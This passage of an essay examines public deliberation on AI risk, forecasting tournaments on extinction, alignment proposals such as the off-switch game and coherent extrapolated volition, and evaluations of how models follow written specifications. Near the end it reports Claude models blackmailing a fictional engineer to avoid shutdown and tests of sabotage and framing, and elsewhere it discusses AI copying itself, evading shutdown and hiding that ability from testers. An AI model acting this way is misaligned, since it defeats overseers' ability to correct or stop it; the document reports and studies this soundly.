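| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | No | They could not add proposals | No |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Not as a main topic | Not in their recommendations | Only indirectly, through a global governing body |
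| US ranking of AI risks, 2023 | As one of many possible risks | Yes, including in the discussion with OpenAI | Only on relying too much on AI |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | No, but participants chose the issues | Yes | In the preamble, not in the 20 proposals |
| AI Risk Inquiry, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Wanting control and knowing how to keep it

Even when participants call for control, they mostly describe what they want and leave others to work out how to achieve it.

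| Recommendation | Goal or means? | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI's autonomous decision-making (Swiss assembly) | Goal | Which decisions, and who enforces the limit |
| Create a body to audit ethical compliance (Swiss assembly) | Means | Whether auditors could detect a loss of control |
| Create a global governing body (People's Panel) | Means | What it could forbid, and how |
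| Test whether people rely on AI too much (US ranking) | Means of measuring a problem | What to do if they do |
| Build AI that defers to people (AI Risk Inquiry) | Means, in outline | How to build it so that it keeps deferring |

It is often reasonable to set a goal without specifying the means, as when passengers demand safe aircraft and leave the design to engineers who know how to build them. But nobody yet has a proven way to keep a superintelligence under human control, so a strict demand for control would bar developers from building one until somebody finds a way, which the people making the demand may not intend. If the demand is only an aspiration, developers can build the system and do their best to control it. Someone who wanted progress to continue could sincerely support the aspiration and oppose the strict demand. An organiser could find out which version participants mean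 by asking what should happen if developers can't meet the demand.

### Statements that put extinction first

Two well-known statements put this subject first, but neither came from a public deliberation. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the organisers kept it short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It made the subject respectable, but it contains only a goal, so people who want to stop building advanced AI can agree with it, and so can people who want to build it first and more carefully than anyone else.

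The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* later repeated the prohibition with the same two conditions. The second condition means the prohibition would remain until the public accepted lifting it, even if every scientist were satisfied about safety. The declaration also requires democratic support for major transitions that AI brings about.

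DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for debaters, argues that it may be impossible to satisfy either condition, because scientists would have to prove a negative about a system that doesn't exist yet and that they can't test as engineers test the materials in a bridge. The difficulty is real, but consensus doesn't require proof. Scientists agree that many vaccines are safe because they looked for harm in large trials and found none. Developers could not run an equivalent trial of a superintelligence and learn from the results, because the first serious failure might also be the last. Supporters of the prohibition could accept all of this and conclude that nobody should build the system.

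Public buy-in would be easier to measure. The support for a ban in the Future of Life Institute's own poll suggests the public has not bought in yet, at least in the United States. But a poll would be a poor basis for lifting the prohibition, because respondents who had thought about the question for a minute would be consenting to a risk they didn't understand, on behalf of people in other countries who hadn't been asked. For the condition to mean anything, someone will eventually have to hold a public deliberation on the question, which nobody has done so far.

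Public deliberations leave out extinction, but expert statements can have gaps too. Landemore complains that in a recent statement about steering AI to benefit society, the signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, but not the public, which they mention only as a beneficiary.

### Do people care more about nearer harms?

One explanation for the gap is that participants have more pressing worries, and polls give this some support. In April 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled a representative sample of Americans. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that 65% believed AI would increase the spread of false information and 56% worried that it would threaten the future of humanity. Majorities of both parties shared the second worry (60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans).

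So people rank a nearer harm higher, but not by much, and more than half also have the larger fear. The phrase "threaten the future of humanity" is loose, and a respondent might have been thinking of extinction, mass unemployment, or children who talk only to chatbots. The poll is also old by the standards of AI. Since then, as Landemore and Tang point out, AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown. These events may have made people more worried, but showing that would require another poll with the same question.

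The other explanation is that organisers avoid the subject. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer questions about how chatbots should behave. Universities and charities may worry that talk of extinction will frighten participants, sound like science fiction, or draw attention away from existing harms. Organisers also want recommendations that somebody can carry out, and proposing a label is easier than proposing a way to control a superintelligence.

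The evidence fits the second explanation better. American participants ranked takeover by AI third among 11 kinds of risk, and Swiss participants closed with a call to limit AI's autonomy. Neither would have happened if participants didn't care. In both cases the concern was present at the start but absent from the detailed recommendations. Still, the Swiss participants could have chosen control as one of their five issues and didn't, so their priorities mattered too. An experiment could separate the two explanations. Organisers could give half of an assembly's small groups an extra hour on the control problem, with speakers who disagreed about it. If those groups still preferred to write about jobs and deepfakes, the agenda would be an unlikely explanation.

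### Should assemblies set the acceptable risk?

An assembly can say something useful about the control problem without solving it. It could decide how much risk society should accept, and for what benefits, while experts work out how risky a particular system is. It could also decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, such as whether they may shut down a data centre that hospitals depend on. If a system behaved dangerously, specialists would diagnose the fault and officials would act within the limits the assembly had set. Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether the officials had acted legitimately.

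This division suits what each group can do. Diagnosing a fault requires speed and specialist knowledge, and describing it to dozens of people might spread information that helps an attacker. AI researchers have no special authority to decide how much danger to accept in return for new medicines, because that is not a technical question. At present, AI companies largely decide it themselves. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators who work for these companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A threshold set by an assembly would at least not come from the company that has to meet it.

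France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is a partial precedent. Its members proposed policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and considered who should bear the cost. This showed that ordinary people can decide how to share burdens. It did not show whether they can choose a level of risk, because the government had already given them the emissions target.

It is also hard to separate deciding how much risk is acceptable from estimating the risk. Suppose an assembly decides that the chance of losing control of a new system must be below one in 1,000. If one expert puts the chance at one in 100,000 and another at one in ten, the threshold doesn't settle whether the company may proceed, and forecasters do disagree this much about the dangers of AI. The assembly's view of what is acceptable will also depend on facts that experts supply, including how large the benefits are and whether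 somebody else would build the system anyway. Experts who wanted a particular answer could get it by describing those facts selectively, without telling the assembly what to value.

The assembly can manage some of this by also deciding what should happen when experts disagree. It might bar a company from training a system until evaluators the company didn't choose all put the risk below the limit, or it might let the company go ahead unless most of them object. Under the first rule, the expert who said one in ten could single-handedly stop the project. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether it is worse to lose the benefits of a safe system or to build a dangerous one, and the public is as well placed to judge that as anyone.

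## Can deliberation settle how dangerous advanced AI is?

Deliberation has not settled how dangerous advanced AI is. In two long exercises, experts and skilled forecasters finished almost as far apart as they began. Agreement on values may not end this dispute, because two people can both want humanity to survive and still disagree about whether a new AI model endangers it. But they may still agree on what to do without agreeing on how large the danger is.

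*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Two people could share every moral premise and still disagree about whether to halt AI development or speed it up, because they differ on a causal premise, such as whether training tends to give AI systems goals of their own. People often leave such premises unstated. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist, points out that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that it is hard to find anyone who states their starting estimate.

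### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

From June to October 2022, Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

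The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of human extinction caused by AI at 3%. The median superforecaster put these at 2.13% and 0.38%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

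*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, it notes that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is a plausible explanation of why people didn't change their minds, but extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong.

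In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format, recalling slow replies, anonymous teammates and fading effort. One wondered whether the team identities had made people stubborn. Other critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute designed a second exercise partly to test these explanations.

### Eight weeks with the other side

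*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

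The sceptics first read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. Everyone then debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with an opponent in which each had to summarise the other's views. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

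They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
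| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group. The gap between the medians did shrink by about a fifth, but much of this had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown since the release of GPT-4 that March. Another now thought AI more likely to take over without wiping people out, which didn't count as a catastrophe under the definition. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (One more raised an estimate to correct a typing error.)

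Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a final survey, both groups listed similar arguments as the best on each side. For low risk, they mentioned that killing every human is hard, that many things would have to go wrong first, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. For high risk, they mentioned that nobody has solved alignment, that progress is fast, and that competition makes developers careless. Some participants still felt that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

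Experts in other fields also find it hard to change their minds. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had and 41% said it was complicated (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*).

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The answers to nearly all of these will be known by 2030.

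The best question for bringing the groups together was whether independent testers would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it did. If it didn't, the concerned participants would worry a little less. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

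The sceptics' low estimates partly explain why this figure is so small. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%. She can't also think there is a 20% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1%, because then her estimate today would have to be at least 0.2% (20% of 1%). Anyone who is nearly sure of something must expect to stay nearly sure, but could still change their mind a lot if something happened that they had thought very unlikely.

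Some popular topics mattered very little. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if the US government made companies test AI systems before release, or if the American economy grew by 4% a year. Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics would give more weight to other superforecasters.

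This could be a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But if members of a citizens' assembly also tend to trust speakers who resemble them, the organisers' choice of speakers may affect the members' conclusions as much as the evidence does.

### A disagreement about when

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

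Rosenberg and colleagues trace this disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. An assembly is unlikely to resolve such a difference in a few weekends.

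Values can still affect how much the difference matters. The two groups will seem very far apart to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. They will seem less far apart to someone who cares just as much about people in the year 2800, because both groups expect serious trouble and the sceptics only think there is more time to prepare. The definition of a catastrophe also involves values. A permanent AI takeover that kept a billion people comfortable would not have counted as a catastrophe in the study, although many people would consider it a disaster. The public could usefully discuss both questions without estimating any probabilities.

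### Who has been right so far?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts had predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

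This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Four AI results are a small sample, and the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The best short-term forecasters also didn't consistently hold any particular view about long-term risk.

The fast progress does weaken one sceptical argument, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. One sceptic said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later. But the groups disagreed about more than timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their tournament estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times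 as high as the superforecasters'.

The adversarial collaboration took place before nearly all of this progress, so its participants might give different estimates now. The organisers also picked them because they disagreed, and 22 people chosen that way can't show how divided experts are in general.

### How would ordinary people judge the risk?

No ordinary citizens took part in the collaboration. They might be easier to persuade, of false claims as well as true ones, because most have not spent years defending an estimate. In deliberative polls on AI, many of the changes came from people who had been undecided.

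Their estimates also seem to depend heavily on how organisers ask for them. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. Another version asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", and gave different examples of unlikely events. Its median was 1 in 15 million, so the first estimate was 750,000 times higher. An employee of the institute, replying to a comment on its announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The difference suggests that many people had no firm estimate and let the question guide their answers.

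An assembly that asks its members for a probability should therefore ask in both forms and discuss any difference.

The collaboration suggests that a serious accident might not make people more worried about AI. Participants considered what they would think if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. In a quick forecast, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe rose to 37%. In a longer forecast, with the scenario worded more carefully, it fell to 17%. Perhaps some of them expected the deaths to frighten governments into acting. With only 11 people, the difference could also be due to chance or wording.

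### Agreeing on a limit instead of an estimate

Suppose a government sets a limit on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and each group demands action if its own estimate is higher. With a limit of 0.01%, the sceptics (0.12%) and the concerned group (20%) both demand action. With a limit of 1%, only the concerned group does. In the first case, the groups can agree on the need for action without settling their factual dispute, because both estimates are above the limit.

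Even a limit of 0.01% would allow a one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. Several sceptics also thought that a small risk was unacceptable. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

The wording of the limit matters as much as the number. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. Both figures are above 0.5%, so the groups would agree that AI exceeds a 0.5% limit on that outcome, though they would disagree about whether it exceeds the same limit on existential catastrophe.

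Whether the two groups agree also depends on whether the limit applies to all AI combined or to each new system. If the total risk were spread evenly over 100 systems, the sceptics would put the risk from each one at about 0.001%, well below a limit of 0.01%, while the concerned group would put it at about 0.2%. They would then disagree about whether each system met the limit, even though they agreed that the total risk was too high.

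The two groups could also agree that action is needed but disagree about which action. The sceptics would need to cut the risk to a twelfth of their estimate, from 0.12% to 0.01%, and they might think that testing and monitoring could do it. The concerned group would need to cut the risk to one two-thousandth of their estimate, which might require stopping development. The sceptics could reasonably object that stopping would give up the benefits of AI to prevent something very unlikely.

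CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability is the right measure, because most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than chance. In its example, a die has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. An assembly could ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and decide which one has to stay below the limit.

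Another option is to agree in advance on what to do if something specific happens. For example, companies could promise to stop training larger models if independent testers find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The factual disagreement helps here, because a sceptic who sees a 1% chance of this happening gives up very little by agreeing, while a concerned person who sees a 25% chance gains valuable protection. Concerned people might still refuse to rely on such a promise, because a system that can avoid being shut down may also be able to hide that ability from the testers.

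## Would agreement on principles help to align an AI?

A company that wanted to follow agreed principles would still have to train its AI system to follow them, and nobody can yet do this reliably. Developers train models on written principles, and this changes how the models behave. But models still break rules that hardly anyone disputes, so agreeing on a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Agreement would help more with choices that every developer has to make, such as whose orders a model obeys and when it should refuse them.

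Critics have given four reasons to think that agreement on principles wouldn't help with alignment. A critic can be right about one and wrong about the others, so the reasons are best considered separately.

### Does choosing the principles come second?

The complaint that the choice of values is "moot" goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that the makers of a friendly superintelligence would have to keep its goals stable while it rewrites its own code, choose something good for it to do, and specify its goals in a way that doesn't accidentally wipe out humanity. He thought the last task was the hardest. For example, an AI that learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until somebody solves such problems, he wrote, the designer's intentions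 "will be irrelevant to the outcome". He compared arguing about those intentions to planning the victory party before a revolution that has no prospect of success.

Bostrom took the questions in the same order in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), asking first how to give a machine any chosen value and only then which value to choose. He pointed out that a programmer who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms a computer could process. Language models have made that part easier, because they learn what people mean by happiness from their training text. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay about OpenAI's training methods, notes that all large language models now have a concept of what is ethical. Getting a model to act on that concept is harder than getting it to learn the concept.

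Yudkowsky gave the best reply himself in the same essay. A superintelligence that reliably pursued its goals would be useless or worse without a good goal, and "you can fail just as easily on the last step" as on the first. He thought most successful revolutions had failed at that last step. Public deliberation is also slow and takes little of the engineers' time, so it doesn't need to wait until they solve the technical problem. If they solved it first, whoever had the solution could choose the goals immediately.

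The objection also applies only to principles that an AI has to follow. A ban on building superintelligence until people can control it applies to companies and governments, and it is more useful the less reliable AI is.

### Could an AI simply do what its operator wants?

In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Researchers now call this intent alignment. The definition does not mention ethics or depend on how much the AI knows. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned.

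On this view, a charity and a mining company could each have an aligned AI without agreeing about anything. Some newer plans also start with obedience. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sketches four steps for stopping an advanced AI from going rogue. The first is to make the AI follow instructions when it would have no real chance of going rogue successfully.

An AI that serves its operator makes the operator's ethics matter more, because it would also make a fraudster more effective. Human assistants sometimes refuse to take part in a crime, or report it afterwards, but intent alignment by itself gives an AI no reason to do either.

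A company that sells one model to millions of people also has to decide whose wishes the model should follow when they conflict. In one of OpenAI's tests, a developer tells a model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should follow the developer's instruction. Little is at stake in this case, but the same rule would matter much more if the developer were a debt collector and the user a debtor asking about her rights.

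Christiano's approach reduces how much people have to agree on. They can build a useful assistant without sharing a view of the good life, but they still need to agree on limits to what operators may do with it and on a rule for conflicts between operators.

### Could an AI learn what people want?

Stuart Russell, whose idea the AI Risk Inquiry adopted, would rather not write principles down. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behavior. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) quotes an earlier version of the first of these principles, under which the machine also has no "innate desire to protect itself".

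The uncertainty is meant to keep the machine correctable. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If the owner switches the robot off, nothing happens, which is worth 0. The robot can act at once or let the owner decide:

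- Acting at once is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2.
- Letting an owner with perfect judgement decide is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, because the owner stops the plan if it is harmful.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the off-switch alone. A robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by deferring. Deferring is also worth less if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls to 2 when the owner is wrong 40% of the time. Above that error rate, the robot would do better to go ahead without asking.

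This is an elegant way to avoid specifying a goal in advance, but the example has only one owner. With many people, the difficulty is often that they want incompatible things, not that the AI is uncertain about what they want. An AI could know for certain that Ana wants to flood a valley to generate electricity and that Ben, who lives there, wants it left alone. It couldn't work out what to do by learning more about either of them.

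Russell recognised this. In one of his stories, a robot loyal only to its owner delays the UN secretary-general's plane so that the owner can get to her anniversary dinner. In another, a robot that cares equally about everyone leaves its hungry owner to make her own dinner, because people abroad need its help more. Russell leans towards giving everybody's preferences equal weight, and considers ignoring any wish to see other people suffer. Both are ethical principles, and I suspect most people would accept the second more readily. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that approaches to value alignment tend to rely on combining people's values, often only implicitly.

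*Brief Notes* adds that aligned AI wouldn't require everyone to agree about everything, and that any practical analysis has to consider the AI's physical resources. More resources would remove some conflicts. If AI could produce cheap electricity another way, Ana would have no reason to flood Ben's valley. But more resources wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should teach a child her parents' religion.

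### Is survival enough of a goal?

By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking for much less than a friendly superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would settle for an AI that could carry out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The task would stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everybody. If alignment only has to achieve this, long discussions about fairness and free speech can wait. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the assumption behind this attitude, which is that preventing AI from killing every human seems too minimal a goal to be controversial, since everyone has an incentive not to die.

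A lot of alignment research doesn't require agreement on principles. For example, engineers can study why a model blackmails people before the public agrees on what principles AI should follow.

But people who all want to survive can still disagree about how much to sacrifice for survival and how to secure it. At the limit Yudkowsky named, his task would kill at least 500 million people on average. Someone nearly sure that AI will otherwise kill everyone might accept that. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, would be horrified.

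People who agreed on the probabilities could still disagree about what an AI should do. A company that used its AI to stop every rival on Earth would have more power than any government has ever had, and the goal of human survival doesn't settle whether the company may do this or who should supervise it. An AI with only that goal might also keep everyone under permanent guard, and people would disagree about whether that is better than a small risk of extinction.

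### Leaving the answer to a wiser humanity

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing principles by building an AI that works out what people would choose under better conditions. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so granting his request would not give him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out humanity's volition as a whole and act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had spent longer growing up together.

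The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree, and three things would make it more cautious. Yudkowsky calls them spread, when the AI can't predict what a person would come to want; muddle, when the person's wishes contradict each other; and distance, when the improved wish would be very hard to explain to the person as they are today. Distance matters less when the AI is preventing something. He wrote that if our unimaginably advanced future selves adored cheesecake for reasons we couldn't follow, this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably would be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

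Yudkowsky also meant the proposal to be open to change. In a 2004 mailing-list post, he explained that the collective volition might change the process, or write something other than a friendly AI. He later said the idea was for a project's second advanced AI, because it was too complicated for the first.

*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes a more modest proposal, from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, that uses public deliberation directly. A jury of ordinary people would debate hard questions, consult experts and vote, and developers would train an AI on the transcripts. For each new question, the AI would simulate a similar debate and follow the result. It could do this many times in a single conversation, which no real assembly could manage. The essay objects that a dozen people from 2025 might permanently decide the future, and that a company could pick jurors who would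 give it the answers it wanted.

### What people would still have to settle first

Leaving the question to an improved humanity still requires agreement. Seth Baum (2020), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that society has no single ethical view for an AI to discover, because what the AI finds depends on decisions about whose views count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them.

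Deciding whose views count means deciding whether to include children, people who will be born next century, and perhaps animals. The same AI might give very different instructions for farming to someone who thinks that animals should count and someone who finds this absurd.

Finding out people's views could mean asking them, watching what they do or, as Yudkowsky suggested, having an AI model their brains. A smoker who wants to quit would say so in an interview but still buy cigarettes. Yudkowsky would side with the person she wishes she were. That seems sensible for smoking, but less obviously so for a devout man who would become an atheist if he knew more. He might regard the change as a loss, and object to an AI that treated the atheist as his real self.

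Combining the views raises the problems that Arrow and Condorcet found. It also raises a new one, because somebody has to choose how much more a strong preference counts than a weak one, or choose a method for working that out. Yudkowsky rejected a simple majority vote, and wrote that a strong, consistent preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. If a weak preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 5, the majority wins by 60 to 50. If the strong one counts as 8, the minority wins by 80 to 60.

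The AI can't easily make these decisions for us. If it asked humanity how to combine humanity's views, it would need a method for combining the answers. Even a process that can rewrite its own rules has to start with some, and different starting rules might never lead to the same result. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), which calls for AI to follow the "will of humanity", accepts that a rule for combining people's views is unavoidable and takes no firm position on which rule is right.

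GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* argues that people with an interest in the result could also manipulate all three decisions. For example, a government could exclude its exiles, or spend a decade spreading propaganda before the AI starts collecting people's views.

It is also uncertain whether improved people would agree. *A theory of appropriateness* recounts a story from this literature in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist eventually accept each other's arguments and refrain from imposing their morality on one another. The paper expresses doubt that the idea behind the story is a useful way to think about AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. If there is no such endpoint, Yudkowsky's AI would do very little, which he would have considered a safe failure.

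The result would also be difficult to check. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which had a chatbot interview 500 Americans, favours an explicit statement of what people care about, because outsiders can audit it and trace bad behaviour back to it. Nobody could do either with the imagined wishes of people who don't exist. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* makes a similar case for its fixed minimum standard. An AI that followed the wishes of an idealised humanity would deceive people if it concluded that this humanity would approve of some kindly deception, whereas a rule of honesty would forbid the deception whatever the AI had concluded.

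Indirect approaches require less agreement, because people would have to accept only a procedure instead of a full list of principles. But they would have to accept the procedure before they knew what it would produce, and perhaps without a chance to change it later.

### How often do models follow written rules?

Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can make a powerful AI hold a chosen principle was hard to test in 2004. Companies now publish the rules for their models and some measurements of how well the models follow them.

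Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report OpenAI's first full evaluation of this kind. They used 596 short prompts to test 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking read the Model Spec and guidance on each prompt, then graded each answer from 1 to 7. Only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rules.

| Model | Answers that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
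| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The models follow most of the rules most of the time, and they improved a lot after GPT-4o. Some of the improvement probably comes from changes to the Model Spec, since OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote parts of the current version. The best model still broke the rule in about 65 of the 596 cases. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking did no better, though the two-point gap could be chance. GPT-5 Thinking may also have had an advantage because it graded its own answers.

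The prompts were simple, everyday requests without tricks, and didn't cover images or most of the work that AI agents do. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the evaluation doesn't weight the rules by importance. Writing an extra haiku counts as much as giving bad advice to somebody in danger. The scores are therefore better evidence that written rules influence models than of how safe the models are.

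Other work confirms that the content of the rules matters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values because they had read about different specifications. The model that Anthropic trained on the public's constitution also differed, though only modestly, from the one trained on Anthropic's own.

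Replacing one set of principles with another measurably changes a model's behaviour, which weakens the claim that the choice of values is moot.

### Do the principles carry over to new situations?

A superintelligence would constantly face situations that its developers never tested, so it matters whether a model learns a principle or just the right answers to familiar questions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers used three tests that tempt a model to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

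Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. Its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they replaced these with examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Using more examples lowered it to about 1%.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice that fits Claude's constitution. This reduced bad behaviour about as much as the previous method, using one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

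Documents about the constitution helped too, especially when combined with stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, the documents and stories together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants public principles to influence how AIs behave, because they suggest that explaining why a rule is right works better than training a model on examples, and public deliberation produces reasons as well as rules.

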